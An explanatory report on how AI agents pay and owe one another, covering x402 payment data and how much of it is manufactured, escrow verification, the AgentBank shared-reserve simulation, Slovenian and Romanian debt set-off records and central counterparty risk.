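Suppose an agent requests market data from a paid web service. Under x402, a protocol that Coinbase introduced in May 2025, the service replies with the web's status code 402, "Payment Required", along with a price and an address. The agent signs an authorisation to transfer that amount, usually in USDC, a digital token pegged to the US dollar. A company called a facilitator submits the transfer to a blockchain and pays the transaction fee, and the service sends the data.

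If the agent's wallet is empty, the transfer fails, and the agent gets no data and owes nothing. Only the seller can be in debt, between receiving the money and delivering the data.

Other systems postpone the final transfer. *SoK* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of blockchain payments between agents, describes designs in which agents exchange signed payment updates and later settle the total in one transaction. Until then the seller has an unpaid claim, usually backed by money set aside to meet it. For example, Circle Gateway nets signed payments against one another inside protected hardware, and *AgentBank* (Xiang, Perešíni and colleagues, 2026) points out that it keeps the payers' funds fully reserved. Netting of this kind reduces the number of transfers without letting an agent spend money it does not have.

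### What the payment counts include

By the third quarter of 2026, agents had made more than 138 million x402 payments on Base, a blockchain that Coinbase helped to create, up from about 1,500 by mid-2025. *AI agents are on a shopping spree* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports these figures from the analytics company Chainalysis. More than 87% of the payments were for less than 10 cents.

Xiang and colleagues cite a similar figure of 136.7 million payments in 280 days, from *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026). Ling and colleagues examined x402 payments on Base from 17 September 2025 to 23 June 2026. The payments totalled $44.1 million, or about 32 cents each on average. Ling and colleagues traced where the money came from and went, and found that most of the payments were not evidence of independent purchases.

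| Type of payment | Share of payments | Share of value |
|---|---|---|
| Fictitious | 21.2% | 54.1% |
| Within a group of linked wallets | 63.8% | 16.8% |
| Unattributed | 15.0% | 29.1% |

A payment is fictitious if a wallet pays itself or pays within a closed group that never pays anyone outside. Three wallets made 27 million payments to themselves, and all three stopped within the same two seconds in November 2025. Payments within a linked group are harder to interpret. Wallets in such a group share a source of funds or have suspiciously similar addresses, but Ling and colleagues do not claim that each group has a single owner. A company that holds wallets for many customers could produce the same pattern.

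The value of independent purchases therefore lies between $187,861 and $20.3 million. The lower figure is the value of payments from apparently unconnected wallets to services in Coinbase's public catalogue. The higher figure includes every payment that was not provably fictitious, and even that is only about $72,000 a day.

Inflating the payment count costs little because facilitators pay the transaction fees. In the largest example of recirculation, 337 linked wallets made 31.6 million payments to one account, which returned 98% of the money to the wallets' original funder. The count rises each time the same dollar circulates, and so does total revenue in the clearing game.

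These payments also formed few loops between different wallets. Ling and colleagues measured how often a payment link from one wallet to another had a matching link in the opposite direction. The result was 0.025, on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 means every link runs both ways. Very little money passed through one wallet on its way to another.

If agents bought on credit in the same pattern, set-off would cancel little. An agent could rarely get any money back by choosing whom to pay first, and short chains would limit the damage from a bad choice. But these payments are weak evidence about future debts between agents, because most were manufactured or internal, and because a business that receives money in one wallet and spends from another looks like two unrelated participants.

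### Loans, escrow and disputed work

No figures appear to have been published on loans to AI agents, computing that agents buy on credit, or debts within one company's team of agents. Where such debts exist, the agent is probably not the legal debtor. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (Gong, 2026) describes an arrangement in which software acts but a person or institution remains legally responsible. For example, a company that pays its cloud provider monthly owes the bill regardless of which agent used the processors.

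Debts between two agents of the same company are internal bookkeeping. The company can cancel or reorder them without asking anyone, so it could easily act as a central allocator. But it would gain little unless the debts controlled something real, such as which agent gets processor time next.

Owners can also add money when an agent runs out. Chainalysis tracked a set of active wallets, and about 90% of them received another deposit within 30 days, according to Grigera Naón. The clearing game treats external assets as fixed, but an agent that cannot pay today may be able to pay once its owner tops up its wallet.

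Escrow does leave obligations open. The buyer's money goes into a locked account, and the seller receives it after delivering. ASPERN's *Agent-rail traffic, day by day*, a live tracker, counted 17,831 escrows between agents on the Cardano blockchain from June 2025 to late 2026, of which 156 were still open. While an escrow is open, the seller owes work, but the buyer has already set aside the payment and cannot use it to pay another creditor first. The choice at the centre of the clearing game therefore does not arise.

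Someone still has to decide whether the seller has earned the money. *RAILS* proposes a system for making that decision and calls the process "clearing", although the system does not cancel debts or decide whom a debtor should pay. The parties first sign a record of the task, the conditions for accepting the work and the evidence required. After the work is done, several checkers, which can include programs, language models and people, examine the evidence. Their combined verdict determines whether the escrow pays the seller or refunds the buyer, and whether either side loses any collateral it has posted.

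The main safeguard in *RAILS* is a minimum standard of evidence. For a software repair, the parties could require test results from an independent system, so the seller's own report would not be enough to release the money. *RAILS* also covers underwriting, in which a third party promises compensation if the work fails. If a common fault made many agents fail together, an underwriter backing them would owe many buyers at once.

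A central allocator could use such records to screen out empty promises, because the parties would have agreed on what counts as delivery. This screening would not detect sham debts between agents with the same owner.

### A shared reserve for agents

Separate wallets protect agents from one another's losses, but they tie up money because each must hold enough for its own busiest period. Xiang and colleagues' prototype, AgentBank, replaces the wallets with accounts at an automated bank. Owners deposit money and set spending limits for their agents. A payment between two accounts changes only their balances. The bank keeps part of the deposits as a reserve for withdrawals and outside payments, and invests the rest.

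Let Xᵢ be what agent i needs on a given day, and q the amount that is sufficient on 99% of days. The money required is then

separate wallets: Σᵢ q( Xᵢ )

shared reserve: q( Σᵢ Xᵢ )

Suppose each of 100 agents needs $10 on one day in ten. If each agent keeps its own wallet, the wallets must hold $1,000 in total. If the agents share a reserve and need money independently, $180 is enough on more than 99% of days. If they all need money on the same days, the shared reserve must also hold $1,000.

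Xiang and colleagues simulated 1,000 agents, ten to an owner. Compared with separate wallets, AgentBank cut idle money by 77% when the agents' needs were independent and by 52% when their needs had a correlation of 0.3. Owners could have achieved part of this saving by letting their own ten agents share a wallet, which cut idle money by 23% to 46%. AgentBank cut idle money by 38% to 58% compared with these shared wallets.

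The simulation used synthetic payments because so much real x402 traffic is manufactured. If agents built on the same model react to the same news, their needs could be more closely correlated than the simulation assumed, and the saving would be smaller.

**Exposure to other depositors.** An owner with a separate wallet cannot lose money because somebody else's agent withdraws first, but an owner with an AgentBank account can. Suppose the bank's investments fall in value, so that its assets are worth 5% less than it owes, and it continues to pay withdrawals in full. If depositors with a share π of all claims leave first, the others eventually recover

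1 − 0.05 / ( 1 − π )

of their money. They get 90% if half of the claims leave first, and only 50% if nine tenths do.

In the simulation, automated depositors claimed the entire reserve within 27 seconds of the loss becoming public, whereas human owners took 2.6 hours. Xiang and colleagues chose the median reaction times, one minute for agents and six hours for people, so the 27 seconds is an illustration, not a measurement of real agents. Still, a human operator might be too late to stop withdrawals this fast.

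AgentBank's standard rule removes the advantage of leaving first by paying every withdrawal at the same reduced rate, which is 95% in this example. This resembles the pro-rata rule in the Eisenberg-Noe model, and it leaves no loop uncleared because all the claims are on the bank. However, recovery depends on how quickly the bank recognises the loss. Human owners recover 93.4% if the bank is one minute late and 90.2% if it is 30 minutes late.

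The order of payment can still matter when the bank is solvent but its reserve is low. Payments to outsiders then join a queue, and the bank stops at the first one it cannot afford. If it has $50 available and a $100 payment is ahead of a $10 one, the $10 payment waits even though the bank could make it. A different rule could settle more payments in the short run, but might leave large ones waiting until they expire.

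Xiang and colleagues also replayed a real shortage from April 2026, when lenders with $1.89 billion in a large USDC lending market could not withdraw for four days. They assumed that AgentBank had invested in this market and that depositors tried to withdraw 10% of their money. With a reserve of 10% of deposits, 0.4% of payments by value failed, and with a reserve of 15%, none failed. When agents held the investment directly and had no reserve, 6.5% of payments by value failed.

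AgentBank would therefore create debts where x402 currently has almost none, but each debt would be between the bank and a depositor. Agents would be affected by one another's withdrawals, as the depositors in FRAIL were, but they would not have to choose which of several creditors to pay.

### Set-off among Slovenian firms

Slovenia has run a national set-off system for trade debts for nearly three decades. Firms submit what they owe, and each month an algorithm finds loops of debt and cancels them. Fleischman and Buchman (2026), in *Deepening the Secondary Market*, analysed 111 monthly rounds from May 2016 to March 2025. Both work for the company developing Cycles, a protocol for extending this kind of set-off to other debts, so they have an interest in the results.

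In May 2016, 23,895 firms submitted debts of €381 million, and the system cleared €25.6 million, or 6.7%. Firms can cancel debts in loops without cash, but they still had to pay most of that month's debt in the usual way.

Much of the clearing depended on a few specialised finance firms, which lend to debtors and collect payments for creditors. When Fleischman and Buchman removed these firms from the network and reran the algorithm, the amount cleared fell by an average of 55.5%, although the firms accounted for only 12.8% of the debt. The finance firms connected other firms into long loops, and a loop cannot clear if one of its debts is missing. The calculation does not include any firms that might replace them, so the long-term effect might be smaller.

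A platform that cleared debts between AI agents could have the same weakness. If a few large cloud providers or agent owners refused to join, many small agents that had joined could lose the loops of debt that the platform would have cleared.

Fleischman and Buchman propose that Cycles compute a maximum circulation, as the central allocator in the clearing theorems does. Without money, this cancels only loops. If a fund supplies money, the algorithm can also clear chains, starting with the longest. Clearing the longest chain first can leave a lone creditor unpaid, as in the earlier example with a chain of eight agents, and the fund's owner would have to decide whether that was acceptable.

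The Slovenian records show that a central body can repeatedly find and cancel loops of debt among thousands of separate owners. They come from an older and simpler system than Cycles, so they do not show how Cycles would perform. They also do not show whether a central body can divide an insolvent debtor's remaining money well, because cancelling a loop never requires choosing which creditors to pay.

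### Loops and chains in invoice records

The share of debt that set-off can clear varies widely. Shortening chains can increase it. If A owes B and B owes C, for example, A can pay C directly. In *Multilateral Clearing on Invoice Graphs*, de la Rosa Esteva and Madugula (2026) applied two algorithms to 133,191 Romanian invoices from 2021, worth €19.7 billion. Cancelling loops alone reduced the total by 21.0%, while an algorithm that also shortened chains reduced it by 53.9%.

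The gap was much smaller in a later study by the same researchers, Esteva de la Rosa and Madugula, which used 749,952 invoices from 2012 to 2023. This time the algorithms processed the invoices day by day, with no information about later invoices, and could combine only invoices open on the same day.

| Debts | Evidence | Loops only | With chains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slovenia, May 2016 | Working system | 6.7% | – |
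| Invoices from 2021 | Calculation | 21.0% | 53.9% |
| Invoices from 2012 to 2023 | Calculation | 43.3% | 48.2% |

The two calculations differ in their data and in how they search for loops, so the increase from 21.0% to 43.3% has no single explanation. The later result is a better guide to what a running service could achieve, because it does not require knowing future invoices. Both calculations assume that every firm accepts every proposed change.

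A few very large debts strongly influence these percentages. In the 2021 data, the average debt between two firms was €1.33 million, but the median was only €2,232. Only 22.6% of the firms were on any loop.

Even so, two-way debts were far more common than two-way payments between x402 wallets. About 33% of the links between firms were matched by a link in the opposite direction, compared with a score of 0.025 for x402. The two measures are nearly equivalent here because the firms' network is so sparse that hardly any links would match by chance. Loops therefore seem to come from established trade between firms that buy from and sell to each other. Agents that only buy data and model calls would not form loops, but agents that regularly subcontract work to one another might.

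Two firms that owe each other money can cancel their debts by themselves. A central body helps most when a loop involves several firms that cannot see one another's invoices. The 2021 study does not separate these two cases, so it does not show how much of the 21.0% required a central body. The two studies also do not compare central with decentralised clearing, since both algorithms in each study worked from a complete record of the invoices.

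Esteva de la Rosa and Madugula suggest that AI agents could shorten chains locally, with only three agents needed for each step. The three would confirm that both debts were open, reserve the amounts and agree to the change. Both debts would then change together or not at all. The researchers have not tested such a system, and they leave open whether it would need less communication than a central one or whether agents would accept the proposals.

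Agents might have good reason to refuse to shorten a chain, because C then waits for money from A instead of B. If A is less reliable than B, C is worse off even though the total debt has fallen. Cancelling a loop carries no such risk, because nobody acquires a new debtor.

### Participation and legal support

A set-off system can lose users even when it works well. In Slovenia, the number of firms taking part each month fell from about 24,000 in 2016 to about 11,000 in 2025. Romania's national service declined much further, from €6.4 billion of cancelled invoices in 2002 (13.1% of GDP) to €1.3 billion in 2017 (0.7%), according to De la Rosa Esteva and Madugula. Whatever caused these declines, a central allocator cannot assume that members will report every debt just because set-off would save them money.

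The law protects firms that take part. A creditor can take a debtor to court over whatever remains unpaid after set-off, and a firm that invents an invoice risks prosecution. Cycles would add a contract in which members agree in advance to let the system cancel their debts, and would require both parties to confirm each debt before it entered the system.

Courts offer much less protection for the small payments that agents make, since nobody will sue over a debt of 10 cents. An owner with thousands of small claims against another might sue, but only if it could identify the other owner and prove the debts. A platform for AI agents would therefore need its own means of enforcement, such as deposits or the power to suspend an account. The Slovenian and Romanian records contain no evidence on how well those would work.

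### Risk in a central counterparty

Financial markets often use a central counterparty, which stands between all debtors and creditors. Suppose A owes 50 credits to B, and B owes 50 to C. Without money, set-off can't clear either debt, because the debts don't form a loop. If a central counterparty takes over both debts, B's position cancels out, leaving A owing 50 to the counterparty and the counterparty owing 50 to C.

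The central counterparty, rather than B, now bears the risk that A defaults. If A can pay only 20, the counterparty must find the other 30 elsewhere. If many members default together and it runs out of money, every member it owes may lose money, including those that never dealt with the defaulters. In the model of Allouch and colleagues, a central counterparty needs no money of its own as long as every member chooses to pay, but a real one has to prepare for members that cannot pay.

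Counterparties protect themselves by requiring collateral from each member and contributions to a common default fund. But Fleischman and Buchman cite research showing that counterparties may demand more collateral when markets are already under stress and members are short of cash. Requiring collateral from AI agents would also bring back much of the prefunding that credit was supposed to replace.

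Set-off leaves each remaining debt with its original creditor, so the body that runs it does not take on the risk of default. It also clears less debt than a central counterparty when there is no money to start chains of payments. In Fleischman and Buchman's calculation based on the Slovenian network, the gap is clear when no funds are available but narrows quickly as funds are added. Their model leaves out the cost of a counterparty's failure and the cost of collateral, so it compares only how much debt remains.

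Having several counterparties limits how much depends on any one of them, but it also hides loops of debt. In one example, trader A owes $100 to one counterparty, which owes $100 to trader B. B owes $100 to a second counterparty, which owes $100 to A. Neither counterparty can see the whole loop, so A and B must find $200 between them to make payments that would cancel out if the debts were cleared together. If two agent platforms each cleared only their own members' debts, the same kind of loop would go unpaid when the agents had no credits.
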